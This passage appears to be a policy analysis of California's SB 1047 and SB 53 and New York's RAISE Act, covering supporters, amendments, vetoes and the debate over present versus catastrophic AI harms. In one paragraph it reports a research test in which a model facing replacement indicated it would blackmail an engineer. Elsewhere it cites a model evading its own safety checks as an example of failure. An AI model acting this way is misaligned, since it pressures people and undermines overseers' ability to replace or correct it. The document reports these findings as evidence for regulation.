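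Even with that correction, the risks could still be called hypothetical, since a risk can be much smaller than extinction and still be unproven. Wiener responded with expert opinion. A biologist at MIT expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and OpenAI and Anthropic had named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as potential dangers of their own models. A company's admission that its product may become dangerous is some evidence, but these were forecasts, and nobody could yet point to an attack. Wiener blurred this a little when he told KQED that the bill dealt with "harms that people are trying to perpetrate today". People do try to attack power grids, but SB 1047 was about whether AI models would make such attacks much easier.

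Some present-harm advocates objected to the word "existential" for the opposite reason. An article in Tech Policy Press, whose author had testified for the discrimination bill AB 2930, quotes a question about an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?" On that view, injuries to individuals deserve the same urgency as disasters, so Wiener's distinction between severe and existential risks misses the point.

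Wiener then explained that Congress often packages proposals on a subject together, while California's legislators usually consider them one at a time and do not expect one bill to solve every part of a problem. This is a good answer to the charge that SB 1047 was incomplete, and it suits the subject because a law on election deepfakes and a law on testing large models restrict different people at different times. As Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out, SB 1047 focused mainly on how companies develop models, unlike state efforts to curb the effects of AI outputs.

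Even so, addressing present harms and catastrophic risks in separate bills was partly a choice. SB 1047 already included CalCompute, which has little to do with preventing a cyberattack. Its drafters could also have required tests for discrimination, as Encode and the Future of Life Institute had proposed to Congress in 2023, though that would probably have brought in new opponents. Separate bills also carry a risk for present-harm advocates, since legislators can pass the one on catastrophes and drop the one on discrimination.

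### The nine bills

Wiener wrote that the session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, of which about 30 were still pending. He listed nine as answers to Lofgren's concerns, but they are spread very unevenly across the five harms she named.

| Harm named by Lofgren | Bills on Wiener's list |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | AB 2355, AB 2655 and AB 2839 (election deepfakes and AI in political ads); AB 3211 (disclosure by chatbots); SB 942 (tools for detecting AI-generated content) |
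| Nonconsensual deepfakes | AB 1856 (sexual deepfakes); SB 933 (AI-generated child sexual abuse images); AB 1836 (digital replicas of dead people) |
| Discrimination | AB 2930 (assessments of automated decision tools) |
| Environmental impacts | None |
| Workforce displacement | None |

Wiener claimed to cover only discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation, so the two empty rows are consistent with his claim, but they leave part of Lofgren's complaint unanswered. He could have said more about jobs. According to Fortune (2024), legislators approved a bill that summer to protect voice actors and audiobook performers from being replaced by AI copies of themselves. Another bill would stop state and local agencies from replacing call center workers with AI.

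The list is good evidence against the claim that SB 1047 had displaced every other AI problem from the Legislature's agenda. It is much weaker evidence on discrimination, which only one bill addressed, and legislators shelved that bill before the session ended. The list showed that the Legislature was working on present harms, but in August Wiener could not have known how many of the nine bills would become law.

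He said that some of the same companies had opposed these bills, but he named neither the companies nor the bills. The remark is plausible, given the trade groups' record on children's privacy and social media feeds, though at least one company, the personnel software maker Workday, had helped develop AB 2930. If the remark is true, it weakens the companies' claim to care about present harms. It also suggests that defeating SB 1047 would not have cleared the way for other bills, since the same lobbyists would still have fought them. It has little force against Lofgren, because it was about companies and she had not opposed any of the nine bills in her letter.

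### Encode's reply

A week after the House members' joint letter, the youth organization Encode replied to Pelosi and the eight signatories in *Setting the Record Straight*. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, wrote that deepfakes and misinformation needed regulation and that the members were "correct that SB 1047 does not address them", a point Wiener had tried to soften.

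Gandhi rejected the conclusion. He wrote that the members had created "a false dichotomy" between short-term and long-term risks, when the country needed to deal with both. Encode was still working on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, violations of civil liberties and the use of AI in warfare. Gandhi had an advantage over Wiener in this argument because his own group had spent years fighting bail software and facial recognition before sponsoring SB 1047, whereas Wiener could point to his colleagues' bills.

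He added that young people might not want to wait because youth activists had warned about social media for years and Congress had done very little. If the members thought AI was a matter for Washington, he wrote, they could pass a federal law that overrode California's.

Gandhi was less convincing when he argued that the catastrophic risks were "no longer purely hypothetical". He wrote that AI systems had already given practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons, and that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary hacking abilities. Both are signs of where the technology may be going, but rudimentary hacking is far less serious than an attack on critical infrastructure, and two months earlier the Assembly's staff had thought it unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

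### What Newsom said before the veto

On September 17 Newsom discussed the bill at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, the same contrast Lofgren had drawn. According to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), he went on, "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?" He seemed to prefer dealing with present harms. He described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical", and he signed several laws against deceptive altered content on the conference stage.

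But he talked at least as much about the industry. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, and he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. He also spoke of a "deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns, which he said even the technology's strongest promoters shared. This suggests he didn't consider those concerns science fiction.

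### How much of the veto rests on present harms?

Newsom (2024) made little of this accusation in his veto message. He objected mainly to how SB 1047 decided which models to regulate. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive ones, although smaller, specialized models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous", and that this could give the public a false sense of security. His complaint was that the bill would protect people too poorly from catastrophe, so adding rules on deepfakes or discrimination would not have met it.

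Newsom came closest to arguing that present harms should come first when he wrote that the bill ignored whether a company used AI in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A law based on those criteria would cover hospital software or a lender's scoring tool regardless of the model's size, and AB 2930 had tried to regulate such tools. But Newsom did not mention discrimination in his veto message. He also complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, which is an argument for regulating less.

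Newsom also used some of Lofgren's vocabulary. He wrote that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and noted that he had just signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks". But he explicitly rejected the conclusion that the state should wait. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He never suggested that SB 1047 had distracted the Legislature from other work, which would have been an odd claim given the bills he had signed that month.

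In his veto message, Newsom thus accepted a mild form of the evidence version of the accusation, in which lawmakers need a better analysis of where AI is heading before they choose a rule. He then recruited experts to study the capabilities and risks of frontier models. If he had thought present harms should come first, he would probably have asked them to study those instead.

Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of his public message. The Los Angeles Times described his long friendships with technology executives, several of whom had given more than $100,000 each to his campaign against the 2021 recall. Google and Facebook had together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other matters. The same weekend he vetoed SB 1047, he also vetoed a Teamsters-backed bill to regulate driverless trucks, which the union saw as a threat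 to its members' jobs. Fear of hurting the industry explains both vetoes better than a preference for addressing present harms does, though it doesn't explain why he signed the law on addictive feeds over the industry's opposition.

Senator Scott Wiener thought Newsom's veto message contradicted itself. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summarized its criticisms as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Representative Zoe Lofgren praised the veto in a statement published by the House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She repeated that AI rules should rest on empirical data and that Congress should write them. Her statement does not mention discrimination, deepfakes or jobs.

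### Did the endorsements answer the objection?

Support from unions and women's groups answered part of this criticism. If SB 1047 had been competing with laws on deepfakes and job loss, the groups that wanted those laws should have been among the first to notice. But NOW, which had campaigned against nonconsensual deepfakes, and SAG-AFTRA, which had just won two laws on digital replicas, both asked Newsom to sign SB 1047. They could have been wrong about their own interests, and by September the bills had little left to compete over. Still, their judgment on whether the bills were competing deserves more weight than the Chamber of Progress's.

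The endorsements did not answer Lofgren's argument. She had said that the evidence for catastrophic harm was thin, and support from a union and a women's organization could not add to it. She was also right that SB 1047 did almost nothing about the five harms she listed, no matter how many of the people suffering from them supported it. After the veto, SAG-AFTRA conflated present and catastrophic harms in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times. The union said that the dangers of AI "are already being experienced" and that regulation was urgent to avoid "inevitable catastrophes". Deepfakes are already causing harm, but that is not evidence that catastrophes are inevitable.

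The endorsements mostly made the objection awkward for outsiders to use. A trade association that fights children's privacy laws sounds less sincere about deepfakes when the performers depicted in them are asking for the bill. The eight House members were harder to dismiss as insincere, since several of their concerns had come from researchers like Bender and they had no obvious reason to feign concern. The endorsements were an even weaker answer to Hanna, who objected to where legislators had put their effort. She had wanted a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations, which SB 1047 would not have provided even with SAG-AFTRA's support.

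## What changed when the coalition returned with SB 53?

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both deal with catastrophic risks while leaving deepfakes, discrimination and lost jobs to other laws. The main change was that SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish how they assess and handle such risks, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Three labor organizations from the 2024 coalition backed the new bill, and many parents', youth and privacy organizations joined them. SAG-AFTRA and NOW are missing from the public lists of supporters. Some opponents still said that lawmakers should deal with demonstrated harms first, but that argument had much less influence by then, and the coalition was probably not the main reason.

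### What SB 53 requires

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September 11 hearing, gives the most detailed account of the final text. The bill applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

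A large developer has to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes, and whether outsiders check its work. It also covers the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. The company sets its own thresholds and precautions. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

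When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Both can include this information in the "system card" that many companies already issue with a new model. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The remaining requirements cover incident reports and whistleblowers.

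Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Under SB 1047, the company could not have released the model while the risk remained unreasonable, and a court could have reviewed its judgment. SB 53 instead requires the company to summarize what it found and follow its own framework, and permits the release if the framework does. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its Board of Frontier Models and its duty for data centers to vet their customers.

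SB 53's penalties are also much smaller. The maximum is $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 allowed for a first violation involving a model just over its threshold. That is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty. "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill," Wiener told the Assembly privacy committee in July, according to the CalMatters transcript.

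### The governor's experts

Wiener started with only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the two parts of SB 1047 that Representative Zoe Lofgren had liked. Frameworks and reports were not yet in the version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing. No opponent wrote to the committee in time for the hearing, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May.

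Wiener was waiting for the report that Newsom had commissioned after the veto. It came out on June 17. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, led the work. They recommended published safety practices, incident reports and protection for employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. They also favored independent evaluations, but did not endorse a bill. Wiener put most of these proposals into SB 53 in early July.

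The report advised legislators to consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Skeptics of SB 1047 had wanted something similar. In reply, the committee's staff wrote that a search engine can point someone to dangerous pathogens, while a frontier model can pull the information together and guide the person through making one. This account of how the danger might arise is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much danger a model adds.

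The report argued more convincingly for disclosure than for any particular estimate of the danger. It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. AI companies know the most about what their models can do, so a law that makes them publish their findings would help everyone else judge the risk. By this reasoning, the shortage of evidence that Lofgren had cited against SB 1047 is a reason to pass SB 53. A disclosure law also avoids her objection that no standard test for critical harm existed, because a company can comply by describing whatever tests it uses.

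### Who asked for the late amendments?

Amendments first strengthened Wiener's bill, then weakened it. On July 16 the Assembly privacy committee added a requirement for yearly independent audits starting in 2030, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Amendments on August 29 and September 5 removed the audits and much else. The table compares the version that left the July hearing with the final bill, and its last column draws on letters and testimony in the committee's records.

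| | After the July hearing | Final bill | Who is on record as asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | CalChamber objected to audits |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million | Nobody; CalChamber disliked any test of company size |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Nobody; CalChamber wanted time to correct violations |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Not protected | CalChamber wanted a new definition that still covered them |
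| Local rules on frontier models | Not mentioned | Preempted | Nobody |

Only the audits have an obvious public opponent. Ronak Daylami, representing CalChamber, told the July hearing that her members were "heavily concerned". She argued that developers understand the technology best and that a "cottage industry" of auditors would not improve safety. Legislators probably removed the audits on August 29. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that they had done so "last week" but still describes contractors as protected. Contractors appear to have lost that protection only in the September 5 amendments.

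The final bill protects fewer workers than CalChamber proposed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes a letter in which the chamber objected to calling contractors "employees" because this might cause confusion in other areas of employment law. The chamber proposed the term "covered person" for both employees and contractors. The July bill defined an employee as anyone who performed services for the company, but the final text covers only the company's own risk specialists. This excludes most employees and all contractors, including outside testers hired to look for dangerous behavior in a model.

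The final bill lowered the maximum penalty for the worst repeat violations but raised it for minor ones. In the July version, the $10 million limit applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The limit for a first violation of that kind was already $1 million. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried a maximum fine of $10,000, and the company had 30 days to correct a first one. The final bill replaced these tiers with a single limit of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity, and removed the correction period. Careless companies may be worse off as a result, and in September CalChamber was still complaining about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

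Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million freed companies between those figures from having to publish frameworks or risk summaries. But every frontier developer now has to publish a basic report, report serious incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, whereas the July version placed no duties on companies below the threshold.

Many smaller changes match requests in CalChamber's July letter. The final bill exempts information that is publicly available elsewhere, lets companies reuse their system cards, excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and removes the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered. Another change broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50.

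Wiener also had reasons to compromise outside the chamber. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, told him in July to settle his differences with the opposition and make sure Newsom could support the bill. Wiener agreed that he needed the administration "on board". According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, his spokesman attributed the amendments to talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said on September 17 that he could not recall many of the details, so any of these parties could have asked for the three changes that have no public sponsor.

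All 38 organizations on the committee's July list of supporters were still on its September list, after the amendments, although some may not have had time to update their positions. The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for audits in SB 1047, supported SB 53 in August, before the audit requirement was removed, and was still listed in September.

Criticism came mostly from journalists and the committee's own staff. The Transformer article called the bill's remaining enforcement more "trust" than "verify", a play on the slogan of the governor's experts. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* later criticized the law's protections for whistleblowers. The staff pointed out that the audits had followed the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. Some allies may have objected in private, but a public objection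 in the last two weeks could have given Newsom a reason for another veto.

### Who came back and who did not

By September 11 the committee listed 54 supporters of SB 53, counting Encode once. SEIU California and the Iron Workers had registered support for SB 1047. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which had appeared only on the 2024 sponsors' final list, sent a representative to speak for SB 53 in July. Oakland Privacy, which had supported SB 1047 only if it was amended, supported SB 53 without conditions. The committee's list included existential-risk organizations, such as Redwood Research and the Existential Risk Observatory, as well as Common Sense Media, which advises parents on media and technology.

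The parents' and youth groups joined late. Eleven organizations, including ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Public Interest Privacy Center, are on the September 11 list but not on the July list or the one in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which staff verified on September 9. All eleven went on to sign the September 24 letter to Newsom, so they probably registered together in the bill's last week in the Legislature. By then the bill had been weakened and legislators had finished amending it, so these groups are unlikely to have had much influence on its contents. Several of SB 1047's best-known supporters had also added their names after that bill was finished.

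The floor analysts' list includes some names missing from the committee's, including the California Democratic Party and the Omidyar Network. Democrats had been openly divided over SB 1047, so the party's support made backing SB 53 safer for a union or youth group that cared about its standing in the party. The Omidyar Network was Encode's first funder, according to InfluenceWatch. Omidyar's chief executive also praised the bill in *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, so at least this donor made its position public.

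SAG-AFTRA and NOW are on none of the 2025 lists. This does not show that they had changed their minds, because both endorsed SB 1047 only after it left the Legislature, so a committee list would have missed them in 2024 too. However, they also did not sign the September 24 letter, which reached Newsom at the same stage as their own letters had in 2024. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* includes a photograph of a SAG-AFTRA official beside the governor, but it was taken at an October 2024 event about tax credits for film production. Either group could have contacted Newsom privately. The sponsors also had less need for famous supporters because the bill was based on the governor's own report.

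Several other supporters of SB 1047 are missing too: the United Food and Commercial Workers, the Latino Community Foundation, Consumer Watchdog and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund was a sponsor in 2024, and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, took its place. The large civil-rights organizations that had stayed off the SB 1047 lists did not register for SB 53 either.

### The letter of September 24

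Encode (2025) and the youth coalition Design It For Us led a letter that went out the day after the Legislature formally sent SB 53 to Newsom. The groups argued from the history of social media, believing that companies had damaged "an entire generation of young people" while nobody was watching. That argument could have supported a much stronger law, but they asked for nothing beyond what SB 53 already contained and praised it for covering only "the very largest companies".

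In their letter, the groups also described the bill a little too generously. They wrote that it "allows employees to report evidence of catastrophic risks", when it protects only the employees whose work concerns those risks. They quoted the experts' principle of "trust but verify" and said that SB 53 put it into practice, without mentioning that legislators had removed the audits. This is normal in a letter asking for a signature, but it makes the letter poor evidence of the bill these groups would have written themselves.

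Newsom signed five days later, well before his October 12 deadline. The letter may have reassured him that children's advocates would welcome the law, but the bill was already based on his own experts' advice, and his office had taken part in the talks over its wording.

### What became of the objection?

Industry groups were still complaining about hypothetical risks in July. The Chamber of Progress wrote to the committee that SB 53 would make companies spend their time "preparing for hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". CalChamber ended its July letter by urging legislators to focus on "actual risks and harms". Lofgren had used similar language a year earlier. The Chamber of Progress seems to have reused older material, since it also attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was no longer in the bill.

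CalChamber made a nearly opposite argument in the same letter and repeated it in September with two other trade groups. Because SB 53 applied only to large developers, they wrote, it failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with fewer resources, and quoted the governor's experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The risks they meant were catastrophic, the kind that Lofgren's letter, which CalChamber had publicized in 2024, dismissed as hypothetical.

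This criticism has some merit because, as the experts had said, a small company could build a dangerous model. But a bill that followed their advice would cover more companies, which a chamber of commerce would not usually want. CalChamber probably used whichever argument was likely to slow the bill down.

Assemblymember Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, offered a more sincere version when she asked Wiener whether SB 53 would also deal with chatbots "creating horrible things", or whether the Legislature would still need separate bills for such problems. Wiener said SB 53 dealt with very significant safety risks and the other bills would continue. He had given Lofgren much the same answer in 2024, but Dixon accepted it at once. Legislators passed two chatbot bills that session. Newsom signed one and vetoed the other, which had more substantial limits, according to EPIC's *California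 Tech Legislation Roundup*.

Neither committee analysis mentions the eight House Democrats who had given the objection its weight in 2024. In the record, the objection now came mainly from trade groups, which were less credible as defenders of the victims of deepfakes and discrimination.

### Why did it lose its force?

Business groups' response changed mostly because the bill was weaker. CalChamber took no position on SB 53 while it contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, but opposed it once Wiener burdened companies with duties to publish and report. The bill had included catastrophic risks since the spring, in its definition of what a whistleblower could report, so the trade groups can't have been objecting mainly to the Legislature's interest in unlikely disasters.

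SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 but neglects present harms just as completely, so weakening the bill did not answer the objection. The report by the governor's experts, which carried Li's name, did more to answer it. Legislators who had wanted evidence first could now vote for a law that drew on that report and was meant to produce evidence. Business groups quoted the same report against the bill, so the two sides were mostly disputing how to apply its advice.

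New findings about AI models also helped, though less than the length of the staff's discussion suggests. Some of the staff's examples were old, including the drug-discovery system that Encode had cited in its 2023 letter and a 2023 classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to plan a pandemic. Others were recent, such as a test in which researchers let an Anthropic model learn that an engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and the model indicated it would blackmail him. Newsom's experts wrote that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown even between their March draft and their June report. The staff were more cautious, calling these risks "less-established" than deepfakes or bias and noting that the troubling behavior had occurred in research settings.

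Anthropic was not yet on the list of supporters at the July hearing, so its endorsement does not explain the hearing's milder tone. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes the company as the first major developer to back SB 53. Its support probably made signing easier for Newsom, who had worried about driving the industry away. It also gives some weight to the suspicion that companies prefer laws on remote dangers because such laws require little of them. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and other large developers already followed, and praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The company did have an interest in a rule that would stop competitors from cutting back on safety. But the final bill lacked the audits, and a company that already publishes its safety policies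 gives up little by supporting a law that requires it to publish them.

The votes provide little evidence that a broader coalition moved legislators. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7, a clearly wider margin than the 48 to 16 for SB 1047. But the Senate approved the final text 29 to 8, almost the same as the 30 to 9 for SB 1047, even though SB 53 required much less of companies. The decisive change was that Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53. SEIU and the Iron Workers had supported both bills, so their endorsements cannot explain why he treated them differently.

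## Did similar alliances form in New York and Illinois?

A looser version of the California alliance formed in New York, and apparently none formed in Illinois. Parents, students and the youth organization Encode campaigned for New York's frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Labor groups reportedly supported it too, but they are hard to identify. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, on condition that the Legislature replace most of its text. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its known supporters are mainly AI companies and AI policy nonprofits.

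### What New York's Legislature passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, and the New York Legislature passed it on June 12, 2025. It covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. They would have to write a safety and security protocol before releasing a model, publish and follow the protocol, review it every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

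The bill also prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The ban on release and the large fines made RAISE closer to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, than to SB 53.

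Accounts conflict on whether the bill still required audits when it passed. In a letter reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, the free-market think tank and several trade groups attacked a clause on annual independent audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the Legislature passed the audit requirement and negotiators later removed it. But Andrews's summary, published after the bill passed, does not mention audits, so legislators may have dropped them before the vote.

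### Who supported the RAISE Act?

Encode was an early supporter of New York's RAISE Act. When the bill passed, Encode's Adam Billen said the Legislature was protecting New Yorkers from AI harms "rather than waiting until they're already here", and compared the bill with the failure to regulate social media. By October, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the bill had "broad support from labor groups", as well as from startups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton. The article doesn't name the labor groups.

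Several well-known groups joined Senator Kristen Gonzalez at a May 2025 press conference for a package of AI bills that included RAISE. None of them mentioned RAISE in the statements she published, so their attendance doesn't show that they endorsed it. *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (Gonzalez, 2025) names advocates from the state's union federation (the New York State AFL-CIO), the Public Employees Federation, Common Sense Media and two privacy groups, EPIC and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. Several spoke mainly about Congress's proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and the AFL-CIO's president thanked the sponsors of a different bill, S7599, on automated decisions by government agencies. Hochul also signed S7599 in December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025).

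S7599 was a much more natural cause for the federation. The New York State AFL-CIO's web page *Artificial Intelligence* promotes bills on software that evaluates workers and on a 2 percent tax on companies that replace 15 or more employees with AI. Unions in the state can also make their support very visible when they want to. The New York State Assembly's announcement of the NY FAIR News Act, which regulates AI in journalism, lists the AFL-CIO, SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America East and others as endorsers and directs readers to their memorandums of support. Labor support for RAISE may have been real, but there is much less evidence of it.

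Other supporters came forward only after the bill had passed. On November 13, Dance/NYC's *Urge Governor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) asked the arts community to press for a signature to "build towards a future of AI protections for cultural and other workers". RAISE would not have directly helped a dancer whose image a company copied. Dance/NYC seems to have hoped that a first AI law would make later ones easier to pass, which is the opposite of the worry that catastrophic risks crowd out present harms. Dance/NYC also said the bill required third-party audits, which may already have been untrue.

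Four days later, the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, cosigned a coalition letter. The group published an excerpt that relies on the comparison with social media, but did not list the other signatories with it (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). In mid-December, two students made their case in the Buffalo News by contrasting the rules students live under with the lack of rules for AI companies. The Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push for Gov. Hochul* (2025) promoted their article.

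No civil-rights organization is named on record as supporting RAISE. The two privacy groups at the May press conference come closest, but their presence is weak evidence of support.

### The parents' letter

On December 12, more than 150 parents sent Hochul a letter asking her to sign RAISE "as passed" (full text in The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). The Tech Oversight Project organized the letter with ParentsTogether, whose political arm had written to Newsom about SB 1047. Some of the parents had lost children to what they called the harms of AI chatbots and social media. The parents signed as individuals, mostly with a first name, an initial and a hometown.

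Like the groups that had written to Newsom about SB 53 in September, the parents cited the damage social media had done to young people and the spread of frontier models into products that minors use. They wrote that a developer that discovered an extreme safety problem could keep it secret, so the state should require tests and reports.

The parents connected this history with a law on catastrophic risk by giving three examples of a "catastrophic failure mode": a model that encourages self-harm in minors, one that helps produce bioweapons, and one that evades its own safety checks. They wrote that in each case the bill would stop the company from releasing the model until it had fixed the problem.

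That is right about bioweapons but mostly wrong about self-harm. The ban on release applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that found its chatbot encouraging self-harm could still have released it unless the likely toll reached 100 deaths or serious injuries. The bill was also aimed at particular kinds of harm, such as weapons of mass destruction and crimes that a model commits with little human involvement. Bad advice to a depressed teenager fits those poorly, even if a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could well hurt 100 children. The ban would have covered a model that evades its safety checks only if the evasion created a risk on the same scale.

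The parents were asking for more than RAISE contained, perhaps because some of them knew first-hand by then that chatbots could endanger children. They were also inconsistent about the bill's strength, praising its strictest rule, the ban on release, while assuring Hochul that RAISE, like SB 53, relied on "transparency rather than prescriptive mandates".

Their argument about secrecy was better. Published safety plans and mandatory incident reports would show the public something about how carefully a company works. Parents have good reason to want that information from the companies whose chatbots their children use, although the reports would mostly concern catastrophes.

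### Hochul's rewrite and the final agreement

The letter went to a governor who could still change the bill. After a bill passes in New York, the governor and legislative leaders can agree on "chapter amendments," and the governor signs the bill on the understanding that the Legislature will enact them soon afterward. Newsom did not have this option with SB 1047.

By December 11, Hochul had sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with nearly the exact text of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* compares the two versions in detail. The table's final column relies mainly on the sponsors' account, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

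| | As passed in June | Hochul's draft | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Allowed | Apparently allowed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some cases where nobody has been hurt | Mostly after harm has occurred | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
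| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |

Lapowsky's sources told her that Hochul presented the draft as "take it or leave it". The sponsors had wanted a law stronger than California's. *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (Route Fifty, 2025) reported that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy, which made a veto look likely. The two sides reached a deal within about a week. City & State (2025) described it as the California law with "just a handful of changes to strengthen it".

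Hochul signed RAISE on December 19. The agreed revisions had to come in a separate bill, so she formally signed the text the parents wanted, and the revisions had still not been added in early January, as Schwartz (2026) notes in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) dates the amending bill to January 6, 2026, and the Legislature later adopted it.

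The parents kept the published safety plans, the incident reports and enforcement by the attorney general. They almost certainly lost the ban on release, the provision they had tied most closely to their children. The sponsors did not include it in their list of what they had won, and it was never in SB 53. The final definitions also suit the parents' argument less well, because they follow SB 53's single-incident rule, under which a hundred children who hurt themselves separately would not count.

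The parents had also praised RAISE for not creating "a new bureaucracy". The final law did create one, an office in the Department of Financial Services that developers fund through fees. The office can write regulations and publishes a yearly report on AI safety, so it may well help families more than having no new bureaucracy would have.

The changes that strengthened Hochul's draft are hard to credit to the parents. The sponsors won a shorter reporting deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and the new office, none of which the parents had specifically requested. Legislative leaders' power to refuse the draft probably mattered more. Catastrophic-risk advocates were pressing for the same outcome. On LessWrong, a web forum where many people worry about extinction from AI, *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* asked New Yorkers to help keep the bill from being weakened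 to the level of SB 53.

Both sides had also raised money for Hochul. The American Prospect reported recent fundraisers by the investor Ron Conway, who opposed RAISE, and by the industry association Tech:NYC. Lapowsky reported that a fundraiser held by Bores brought in $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. The parents could bring sympathy and publicity, which may have made a veto less attractive. But Tech:NYC (2025) had reason to be pleased with the result, and welcomed the alignment with California.

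### Illinois starts from a finished model

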